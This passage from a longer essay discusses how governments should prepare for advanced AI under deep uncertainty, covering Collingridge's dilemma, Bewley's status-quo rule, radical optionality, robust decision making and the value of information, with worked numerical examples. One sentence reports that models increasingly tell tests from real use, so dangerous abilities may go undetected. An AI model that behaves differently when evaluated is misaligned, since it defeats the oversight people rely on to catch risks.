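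Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, are less impressed by the 1976 Act, because courts have struggled to apply it to works made with AI. Their worse examples include California's fire-safety rule for furniture, which became a de facto national standard and filled American homes with flame retardants that may be toxic. They also cite recent AI bills in California and New York that applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The drafters meant to cover only the very largest models, but computing power keeps growing, so the threshold covers more models than they intended.

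The general problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, they have built firms, jobs and habits around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. By the time people worried about smog and traffic, whole cities depended on cars.

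People who oppose early rules tend to use only half of this dilemma. The other half is that waiting also has a drawback, because the knowledge arrives after the easy opportunities to act have gone. Collingridge still wanted governments to act early, but to favour choices that they could easily reverse if they found out they were wrong.

Dickinson and Frazier want any AI statute to expire unless the legislature renews it, and to take effect only once an agency has the expertise to enforce it. They doubt that politicians will be so patient, and would rather leave most AI harms to ordinary liability law, under which victims can already sue over a defamatory chatbot or a defective car. That works when the victims survive and the company can pay. Their rule about expertise also depends on preparation, because somebody has to train the agency's staff before the law can take effect. A sceptic about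 early legislation can accept their whole case and still want a government to hire those staff now.

### Bewley's rule: when in doubt, change nothing

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley published a theory of choice that makes the step from ignorance to inaction precise. In standard decision theory, a person assigns one probability to each event and picks the option with the highest expected value. Bewley's decision-maker has a set of probabilities, containing all those the evidence allows. One option counts as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under *every* probability in the set. If each option does better under some of the probabilities, neither counts as better. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set.

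Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £40 billion of damage if a certain AI disaster happened. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the expected gain from starting the programme, in billions of pounds, is

40*p* − 1.

The programme breaks even when *p* is 2.5%. Suppose the evidence shows only that *p* is between 0.5% and 10%.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected gain from starting the programme | Expected gain from closing it, if it already exists |
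|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −£0.8 billion | +£0.8 billion |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +£3 billion | −£3 billion |

Starting the programme looks good if the probability of disaster is 10% and bad if it is 0.5%, so it is not better at every admissible probability. A government that follows Bewley's rule therefore leaves things as they are. This is the most rigorous form of the argument from lack of precedent, and it does not assume that the disaster is unlikely.

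Now suppose an earlier government had already started the programme, and ministers are deciding whether to close it. Closing it looks good at 0.5% and bad at 10%, so they keep it. They have the same evidence and values as before, but they spend £1 billion that they would have saved if they hadn't inherited the programme.

The status quo is not at all obvious with AI. For a company about to train a more powerful model, it could be the world without that model. The company would then have to hold off unless training was better on every admissible probability. For a legislature, the status quo is current law, which lets the company go ahead. The same uncertainty would therefore stop the company from training the model and stop the legislature from preventing it. Cowen can't use Bewley's rule, because he has said that there is no stasis to preserve. "Take the plunge" is a recommendation to change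 course, so it too would have to be better on every admissible probability.

The rule doesn't block all preparation, either. If a programme cost £100 million and prevented the same £40 billion of damage, it would gain £100 million in expectation even at a probability of 0.5%, so the government should start it. Under the rule, a programme is worth starting if its break-even probability, the cost divided by the damage prevented, is below the bottom of the admissible range. If zero is admissible, a measure that helps only in a disaster fails this test at any price. So anyone who argues that ignorance alone rules out such measures has to claim both that the evidence is compatible with zero risk and that doing nothing is the status quo.

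"We cannot predict" is therefore a different claim from "no act is better than another". The first describes a wide range of probabilities. The second is true of two options only when that range includes probabilities that favour each of them, and one has to check this for every measure. Even then, the lack of a ranking is a reason to keep the current policy only under the inertia assumption. Inertia has some practical merits, since changing policy costs money and a government that keeps switching between unranked options may lose every time. But it is a convention for breaking deadlocks rather than a claim about AI.

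### Are we clueless about the long run?

Some philosophers think that our ignorance is much greater than this. Every act affects who meets whom and which children are born, and over centuries these effects come to dwarf anything the agent could have foreseen. James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in ancient Germany whose decision to spare a pregnant woman eventually leads to the birth of Adolf Hitler. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, it seems that nobody ever knows whether they are acting rightly.

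Hilary Greaves (2016) replied that many such cases pose no problem. The bandit has no more reason to expect that sparing the woman will produce a tyrant than that killing her will, so those possibilities cancel out. Greaves thought the problem was real when there are specific reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. A government institute that tests AI models might be such a case. It could catch a dangerous model before release, but it could also reassure the public so well that companies build more dangerous models sooner. Both effects are plausible, either could be larger, and the long-run future may depend on which one is. Andreas Mogensen (2021) combined this kind of cluelessness with a rule much like the first half of Bewley's, and concluded that it can leave even a choice between two charities undecided.

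If that is right about the testing institute, it is equally right about not having one, because leaving AI alone also has vast and unknown consequences. Mogensen's rule does not favor the status quo. If neither option is better on every admissible probability, both are permissible, so the government does nothing wrong by setting up the institute.

The argument would also rule out too much. Fire brigades and schools affect who is born in the year 3000 just as AI policy does, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to close them. Governments mostly justify what they do by its foreseeable effects on people now alive and their children, and they can judge AI preparations in the same way. This will not satisfy someone who thinks all consequences count equally, however distant, because for them a small, clear benefit today does not outweigh an enormous unknown. But they face that problem with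 every decision they make, not only with AI preparation.

### Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Soon after Cowen's post, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to go straight from "we have no idea how this will turn out" to "so it'll be fine". Alexander tried three versions of Cowen's argument and couldn't find one that avoided it.

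Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence one should keep to that low base rate. Alexander asks what the base rate would be if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. There is no base rate for that. Anyone who wants one for AI has to choose whether to compare it to inventions or to new species, and knowing little about AI doesn't settle which is right.

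Or perhaps the idea is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. By that method, thinking of more reasons for the starship's visit, such as missionary work or buying uranium, could bring the estimated risk below half a per cent without making the starship any less dangerous.

Alexander's last guess is that people treat a scenario as impossible until somebody proves it. Some doctors reasoned this way about the new coronavirus in early 2020. They said there was no evidence that it spread between people, but the evidence was missing because nobody had yet done a study.

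These replies work against the arguments that Alexander describes, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar flaw. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%. If a box holds one ball of unknown colour, that rule would give red, blue and green 50% each, which adds up to 150%. The answer depends on how the possibilities are divided up, which was also the objection to counting a hundred scenarios. Ignorance therefore doesn't support "very unlikely" or 50%. It doesn't support Alexander's own estimate of 33% either, which rests on years of thinking about the question.

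Cowen's defenders have better answers than the three that Alexander considered. They can point out that Cowen never said everything would be fine. In his post, he expects a great deal of bad disruption but claims that the good will considerably outweigh it. But that claim is a medium-term forecast about a radical technology, the kind Cowen says nobody can make. So are his claims that AI will prolong American leadership and help with other threats to humanity. Without these forecasts, an agnostic would have no reason to prefer going ahead with AI to pausing it.

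A more promising defence is that Cowen is recommending a general policy. On this view, societies that let people press ahead with inventions whose effects nobody could foresee have ended up richer and freer than societies that didn't, so they should keep doing it. This is a serious argument that doesn't depend on a forecast about AI in particular, but it assumes that AI is relevantly like those earlier inventions. It is therefore a version of the argument from precedent and has the same weaknesses.

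Another reply is that much of the worry about AI concerns the near future. In 1955 nobody could have predicted what nuclear power would do to the world over the next century, but an engineer could say that a certain reactor design might melt down. Whether next year's models will help amateurs make a pathogen is closer to the engineer's question, and Cowen accepts that people can answer questions like that, imperfectly. Uncertainty about the more distant future is not reassuring in itself, because outcomes could be much worse than the central guess as well as better.

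### What counts as evidence

Lawmakers usually make this argument without decision theory, saying they will act when they have evidence. Dickinson and Frazier want any federal AI law to be "narrow, evidence-backed, and temporary." Almost everyone accepts the need for evidence, but people disagree about what qualifies and what to do while there is so little of it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The 2025 edition had warned that it might be impossible to limit the damage after a sudden leap in abilities. A United Nations scientific panel similarly warned in July 2026 that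 clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Some of the evidence about AI is getting worse, though those who want to wait assume it will improve. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

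In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence of risk can come from simulations, comparisons with other industries, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave, as well as from observed harm. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. This example makes their case look stronger than it is, because physicists have a reliable theory of bombs and nobody has one of advanced AI. AI companies provide a better example. In 2025 several of them tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, without waiting for anyone to try. They treated missing evidence as a reason for care, unlike the doctors of early 2020, who had taken it as a sign of safety.

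Governments have to decide in the meantime. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé note that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Evidence that AI can help with certain hacking tasks doesn't show how many more attacks an economy will suffer. They suggest putting less effort into estimating that number and more into making society less vulnerable and keeping harm from spreading.

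Some of this ignorance can also be reduced. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products for years, and oil companies kept their own findings about climate change to themselves. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies. Still, the companies know far more about their models than anyone else, so the California group recommends disclosure rules, access for outside testers, and a system for reporting accidents. These measures are much less drastic than a ban. Without them, a government waiting for evidence has to rely largely on what the companies choose to publish.

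## The case for preparing now without settling on a forecast

The arguments from precedent and from lack of precedent both depend on the assumption that special preparation makes sense only for what we can confidently forecast. A third group of writers rejects that assumption and thinks a real chance of a very large change is reason enough to prepare, as long as the preparations would help in many of the ways the change might go.

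### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should hold off on heavy regulation for now but build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Harvard Law School's notice for an earlier talk on the idea, *Radical Optionality* (2025), describes one position it opposes as "we don't know enough; do nothing".

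Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
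4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

They don't defend the first assumption, but it is a modest one. In a shorter version for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only "some possibility" within about 15 years. Most of the forecasters discussed so far would grant much more.

The third assumption is a reply to people who would leave AI to the market. Winter and Bullock agree that governments overregulated nuclear power, but hardly anyone concludes that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

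The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers all take a long time, and nobody knows how much time there is. A government that waits for unmistakable danger may start with little or no time left. Winter and Bullock also doubt that governments would notice in time, because institutions handle exponential growth badly. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or shrink, while it went on growing by about 25% a year. At that rate an industry doubles roughly every three years, so three-year-old figures show only about half its current size.

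### Is almost any public cost justified?

The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money and political effort governments put into keeping their options open. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance the money is wasted, a 5% chance of improving how the most important invention in history turns out would justify the cost a thousand times over.

That claim implies a figure for the benefit. If a measure costs *C* and would be worth *V* if it worked, a thousandfold return in expectation means

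0.05 × *V* = 1,000 × *C*, so *V* = 20,000 × *C*.

The success of a $50 million testing team would have to be worth $1 trillion, which is believable if the team might prevent a catastrophe. A $1 trillion programme's success would have to be worth more than 100 times the world's annual output. Breaking even would require a benefit of only 20 times the cost. So the argument is very strong for spending on the scale of today's AI institutes and gets weaker as spending grows.

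A 5% chance is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. The argument therefore avoids the common complaint that a small enough chance of a large enough benefit would justify spending any sum on anything. But Winter and Bullock made up the 5% for illustration, and nobody has shown that any particular measure has that chance of working.

Their calculation also leaves out the chance that a measure does harm. If a measure is as likely to worsen the transition as to improve it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures, but that is the hard part, and a large budget doesn't make it easier. The calculation also doesn't help a government choose between two teams that want the same fifty engineers, since both easily pass the test.

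Winter and Bullock see the weakness of such reasoning when others use it. Some defenders of strict precaution say that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a small risk of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI's benefits might also be infinite, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A finance minister could similarly answer them that money spent on AI offices could instead go directly towards preventing nuclear wars and pandemics.

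### Ord's two warnings

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns people who accept that forecasts span a wide range against picking a convenient one. A minister who hears that transformative AI might be three years away or several decades away may feel free to assume the date that suits the government best. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

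The other warning is against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. Ord expects it to last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be left. This may be too pessimistic in some cases. METR's November report changed several forecasts of automated AI research before it had happened, though the report did much less to settle when AI will surpass experts at everything.

Ord also warns people who already work on AI risk against giving up on slow projects. The five-year book project keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if, without that 20% loss, it would be worth more than 1.25 times the best quick project. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. This estimate allows for AI safety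 work being more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects.

The later transformative AI comes, the less the world will look like today's. By 2035 there may be different leading companies and a different balance of power, so Ord is wary of plans that depend on current details. For example, American limits on selling advanced chips to China may help if transformative AI comes soon, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry.

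### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners in other fields have a method, called robust decision making, for finding measures that backfire in some futures. Researchers at RAND developed it, and *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) is an early book-length account. The usual approach is to agree on a best forecast and then choose the best plan for it. According to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), this tends to end in gridlock, because people argue about the forecast, or in overconfidence, because the plan fails when the forecast is wrong.

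Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and run the model again, until the plan does well enough in most of the futures.

The main example is a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. These cost overruns came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and the climate affecting imported water more than the agency expected.

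The agency didn't have to work out how likely that combination was. It could keep the same early steps, compare supply with demand every five years, and act if the gap grew too wide. That change alone cut the number of futures in which the plan failed from about 120 of the 200 to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early recycling and water storage, which failed in 25. Even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported it. The 25 failures don't mean a 12.5% chance of failure, though, because nobody had assigned probabilities to the futures.

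The other example shows how much a conclusion can depend on one hidden forecast. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law under which the US government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that it would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the law saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

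One way to compare plans across futures is by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and the best any available plan would have achieved there. The table gives invented scores for three approaches to AI, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | AI comes early | AI comes in the middle | AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 60 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 (60) | 60 |
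| Build capacity now | 40 (20) | 80 (0) | 80 (10) | 20 |
| Wait | 0 (60) | 30 (50) | 90 (0) | 60 |

Building capacity is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but its score is never far below the best plan's. That result depends on its score of 40 in the early future, shown in the first column. If the new capacity came too late to help in that future, the score would be 0 and the plan's largest regret would be 60, no better than the largest regrets of the other two plans. People can use this method without agreeing on when AI will arrive, but they still have to judge what each plan would be worth if AI arrived early.

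There is little basis for making those judgements about AI. The water agency had a model of its rivers, aquifers and customers, but nobody has anything comparable for advanced AI. Someone also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Planners can still look for the conditions under which a plan fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, does this for the safety policies of AI companies, and finds that they concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Companies and regulators can tell each other in advance what they would do, even if they can't agree on the probabilities.

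Preparing without a forecast is common outside AI. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects strategies that practitioners in many fields use when they cannot forecast outcomes, such as making a system sturdier or giving themselves more time to react. *Enough about AI timelines* suggests that if every new forecast changes a person's plans, those plans may not be robust enough.

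### Betting on the early dates

Critics on one side point to the low score for early arrival. In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed some policies that would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040, including independent testing and better security at AI companies. He then said they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it came in late 2026 or 2027 (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 405*).

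Clark's examples of stronger measures all have drawbacks if AI comes late. Very tight security would make AI companies miserable places to work, and they might later abandon it. Compulsory testing before release would slow development and could provoke a backlash. Loud public warnings about a specific misuse might give someone the idea, or lead people to ignore later warnings if nothing happened. Clark did not say which of these to adopt, but the choice is more pressing now that several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

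Some people who work on AI risk go further and argue that most of the field should focus on AI arriving early. They say that few people are preparing for an early arrival, that it would be more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because the world would still look like today's. Whether they are right depends on how likely each arrival time is and on leverage, meaning how much good the work would do if AI arrived then. Someone who puts 25% on an early arrival and 75% on a later one should focus on the early one only if their work would do more than three times as much good in that case.

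Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. At 50%, someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Experienced researchers who can start today might manage that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The note presents these figures as rough guesses, but they suggest that a government, which has both staff and money, should split its effort between preparing for early and later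 automation.

Acting on early dates can also do harm. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay points out that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead. The companies argue that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first.

### Slowing AI down instead

If institutions take years to build and AI might advance too quickly for that, a government can try to build faster or to gain time. People who want a slowdown think that building faster won't be enough. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI models, by contrast, could hardly write one sensible line of code four years before the essay, and by the time Amodei wrote it they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

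In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

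That objection is also a reason to build government capacity. A slowdown that companies can't quietly ignore needs inspectors who understand the technology and an authority that can punish cheating. Winter and Bullock agree, since a group of companies has no legal power to force a defector to comply. So the two sides sometimes overstate the choice between building capacity and slowing down, and they disagree mostly about whether the slowdown can wait.

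Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the overall risk of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would carry on. They also wrote in April that an international ban or a halt to building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want those measures should support capacity in the meantime. Five months later, the heads of three leading AI companies were speaking in favour of a slower pace. Their statements are far from a law, and a slower pace is much milder than a ban, but they show how quickly what is politically realistic can change.

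A more basic problem is that developing AI can also close off options. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a country may find it hard to withdraw a system that its hospitals and armed forces depend on. Winter and Bullock prefer to regulate late because rules are hard to repeal, but anyone who wants to keep options open has to consider both kinds of irreversibility. They mostly consider the difficulty of repealing rules, although they do want AI companies to guard their models against theft.

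Winter and Bullock allow an exception if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. Preparation may then no longer be enough, they say, and substantial regulation could be necessary. Someone who took METR's November report seriously could argue that this point is close, and Winter and Bullock don't say what evidence would settle whether it is. One reader of Bullock's article said that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

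### Who benefits from waiting to regulate

Critics also suspect that the approach suits the industry, a concern the Future of Life Institute put to Bullock in a podcast interview, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. The suspicion is reasonable. Winter and Bullock say that their policies would put only negligible burdens on AI companies, with taxpayers paying instead. The bargain also spares companies heavy regulation immediately, while the preparation the public gets in return needs budgets and new laws. A government that holds off on heavy regulation without making those preparations is doing nothing. In the United States, even a very light reporting rule fell through. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

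Bullock replies that companies and the public both gain from a competent regulator. If AI suddenly frightens voters, a government that understands the technology is less likely to panic and can write narrow rules. A policy isn't bad just because companies like it. Winter and Bullock also support independent audits and state transparency laws, which counts in their favour because these measures put some burden on companies.

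Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with the tools to regulate will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They say the US government appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic over positions it took in a contract negotiation. Another of Bullock's readers thought a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission would make it much harder to build an expert staff there, a problem more money would not solve.

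### What would count against it

Advocates of preparation sometimes use history selectively, calling AI unprecedented when past cases don't help their argument. Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act to show that early rules fail, and nuclear weapons to show that some technologies need oversight. They also say AI is unusually hard to understand and its future is profoundly uncertain.

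These claims can be consistent. Governments have dealt with new technologies many times, so history is a fair guide to how long agencies take to hire experts and how badly legislators predict inventions, but a much poorer guide to what advanced AI will do. Winter and Bullock depart from this distinction when they partly justify their light touch by saying that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long run. This repeats the argument from precedent, which they admit is almost as rough a rule as the precautionary principle they reject.

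They say most of their policies would become redundant if AI progress plateaued and made it clear that transformative AI is not on the horizon. This is a weak test because many years of little progress can still be consistent with a wide forecast such as Ord's, whose 80% interval spans a century.

Their assumption about lead time would be easier to check. If governments that started late repeatedly built good testing teams within a few months, there would be little reason to start years ahead. The case would also be weaker if countries with large teams made no better decisions than countries without them, or if having a team regularly led to hasty rules. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American equivalent, so comparing how the two governments handle the next dangerous model would provide some evidence, although they differ in many other ways.

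## Is it worth waiting for better forecasts?

A government that accepts the case for preparing may still want to wait until it knows more. Waiting can be sensible, because a few more years of research might show that a programme is unnecessary or aimed at the wrong danger. But the harm may arrive in the meantime. Governments can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to weigh these risks by calculating how much a forecast is worth before they see it.

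### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning it before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966).

Write *a* for an action, *s* for the state of the world, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for how well that action turns out in that state. E stands for the average over all the states, weighted by their probabilities. Without a forecast, the best one can do is choose the action with the highest average payoff. With a perfect forecast, one learns *s* first and then picks the best action for it. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference:

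EVPI = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

Real forecasts are imperfect. A forecaster delivers some report *r*, which changes the probabilities without settling the matter, and one then picks the action with the best average payoff given that report. The expected value of imperfect information (EVII) averages over the reports that might come:

EVII = E over *r* of {max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *r*]} − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

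Neither a perfect nor an imperfect forecast can have negative value, since one can always ignore it, and an imperfect forecast is never worth more than a perfect one. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes between how much information raises expected utility and the most someone should pay for it. The two are the same for a person who cares only about the average amount of money.

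The investor in van Dorp and Mazzuchi's *Value of Information* (2006) can buy a high-risk stock that gains $1,500 if the market rises, gains $100 if it stays flat and loses $1,000 if it falls. The chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, so the stock gains $580 on average. A low-risk stock averages $540, and a savings account pays a certain $500. Without a forecast, the investor should buy the high-risk stock. A clairvoyant who foresees a rising market doesn't change that choice, as students of the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* learn from a similar example. The clairvoyant helps only by foreseeing a flat or falling market, because the investor then switches to savings. The average payoff with the clairvoyant's help is

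0.5 × 1,500 + 0.3 × 500 + 0.2 × 500 = $1,000,

so the investor should pay up to $420 for it.

A better forecast isn't worth waiting for if no possible result would change the decision, however uncertain people are. Forecasts of AI-assisted hacking might range from a 10% rise in attacks to a tenfold rise, but a hospital that would patch its computers in either case has no reason to wait to find out which is right.

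### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a measure against some harm from AI. The measure costs 1, takes three years to build, and averts a loss of 10 if it is ready when the harm comes. The table gives made-up probabilities for when the harm will come, and compares three plans with never building the measure.

| When the harm comes | Chance | Start now | Wait three years for a perfect forecast | Pay 0.2 now and 0.8 on warning in year 3 |
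|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Years 3 to 6 | 0.2 | +9 | 0 | +9 |
| After year 6 | 0.3 | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| Never | 0.3 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Average | | **4** | **2.7** | **4.4** |

Starting now wastes the money in half of the possible futures, because the harm either comes before the measure is ready or never comes. The average net benefit is still 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

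A government that waits three years for a perfect forecast never wastes money, but the forecast comes too late if the harm is due in years 3 to 6, because a measure begun in year 3 won't be ready until year 6. The government gains only if the harm comes after year 6, so its expected gain from waiting is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

Even a perfect forecast today would add only 0.5. The government would build only in the half of the futures where the measure helps, for an average of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, compared with 4 without the forecast. The gain is small, even though the harm could come next month or never, because much of what the government doesn't know makes no difference to its decision. For example, it should start now whether the harm is due in year 4 or year 40.

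A better forecast would help so little that it isn't worth waiting long for. If the 0.2 chance for years 3 to 6 is spread evenly over those years, each year of delay adds 0.6 to the expected loss. The government shouldn't wait more than ten months, even for a forecast certain to be perfect.

An imperfect forecast has to be very accurate to be worth anything here. Suppose an adviser can say today whether the measure would help, and is right 80% of the time. If the adviser says it wouldn't, there is still a 20% chance that it would, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the measure's cost. The government should build it whatever the adviser says, which makes the advice worthless. The advice has value only if the adviser is right more than 90% of the time, and at 95% it is worth 0.25.

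Waiting can still be the better plan if the numbers are different. By waiting, the government gives up the averted loss, *V*, if the harm comes in years 3 to 6. It saves the cost, *C*, in all the futures where it ends up not building. So waiting wins if

0.2 × *V* < 0.7 × *C*,

which means that when the cost is 1, the averted loss has to be below 3.5.

Both arguments against preparing can be put in these terms. People who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies might say the harm is small or unlikely to come soon. If the chance for years 3 to 6 were 0.05, with the other 0.15 moved to "never", waiting would win by 2.7 to 2.5. People who stress how little anyone knows might say a measure designed today would probably be the wrong one. With the original chances, waiting wins if today's design would avert less than 74% of the harm that a design from year 3 would. These arguments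 are reasonable, but they depend on claims about how large, how soon and how preventable the harm is, and uncertainty alone doesn't establish those claims.

The best plan in the table splits the measure in two. The government pays 0.2 now for the slow part, such as training staff or drafting legal powers, and pays the other 0.8 in year 3 if the forecast then shows that the harm is coming. That yields

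5 − 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4,

nearly as much as having a perfect forecast today. It relies on two generous assumptions, that the second part takes no time to finish and that the warning never fails. If the second part takes more than about eight months, or if the warning misses more than about 9% of the harms it should catch, the government would do better to build everything now.

The example also assumes that the measure does no harm, doesn't go out of date, and that a loss in year 30 matters as much as one in year 4. Dropping any of these assumptions would make an early start less attractive. The government also needs probabilities to do the calculation. If it can't settle on any, it may have to fall back on Bewley's status quo rule or on comparing regrets, but it can still check whether any answer would change what it does.

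### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

Spending that can't be reversed is a reason to delay. The government in the example can't get its money back. If it could, it would have less reason to wait, since it could start now and sell the half-built measure if the danger passed. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) has a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth an average of $600 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth an average of $773 in today's money. The firm that waits loses a year's sales but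 avoids owning a factory that makes $100 widgets. If it could resell the factory for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait.

The same logic favours early action against irreversible harm. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a society deciding whether to preserve a natural area or develop it. Preserving the area leaves the option of developing it later, whereas development can't be undone. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, they should therefore be more reluctant to develop it than the average costs and benefits suggest. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion that year.

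Both sides can claim to be keeping their options open, so each measure has to be judged by what would be hard to undo, whether from acting or from waiting. A government that hires model testers can let their contracts lapse, though it can't recover the salaries it has already paid. A statute or a large building is harder to get rid of. The harms from waiting also vary. A company can usually correct a rude chatbot within days, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Option value tends to favour cheap measures against permanent harm, and to count against expensive ones where the harm is easy to repair.

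Waiting has option value only if the government learns something in time to use it. If Ord is right that the uncertainty about transformative AI will last until it arrives, a government that waits gives up years of protection for little benefit.

### Learning in the lab and learning from use

Economists have also studied how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its risks. In this work, waiting means delaying AI itself, so a result that favours waiting is a reason to be cautious about AI but not to put off preparing for it.

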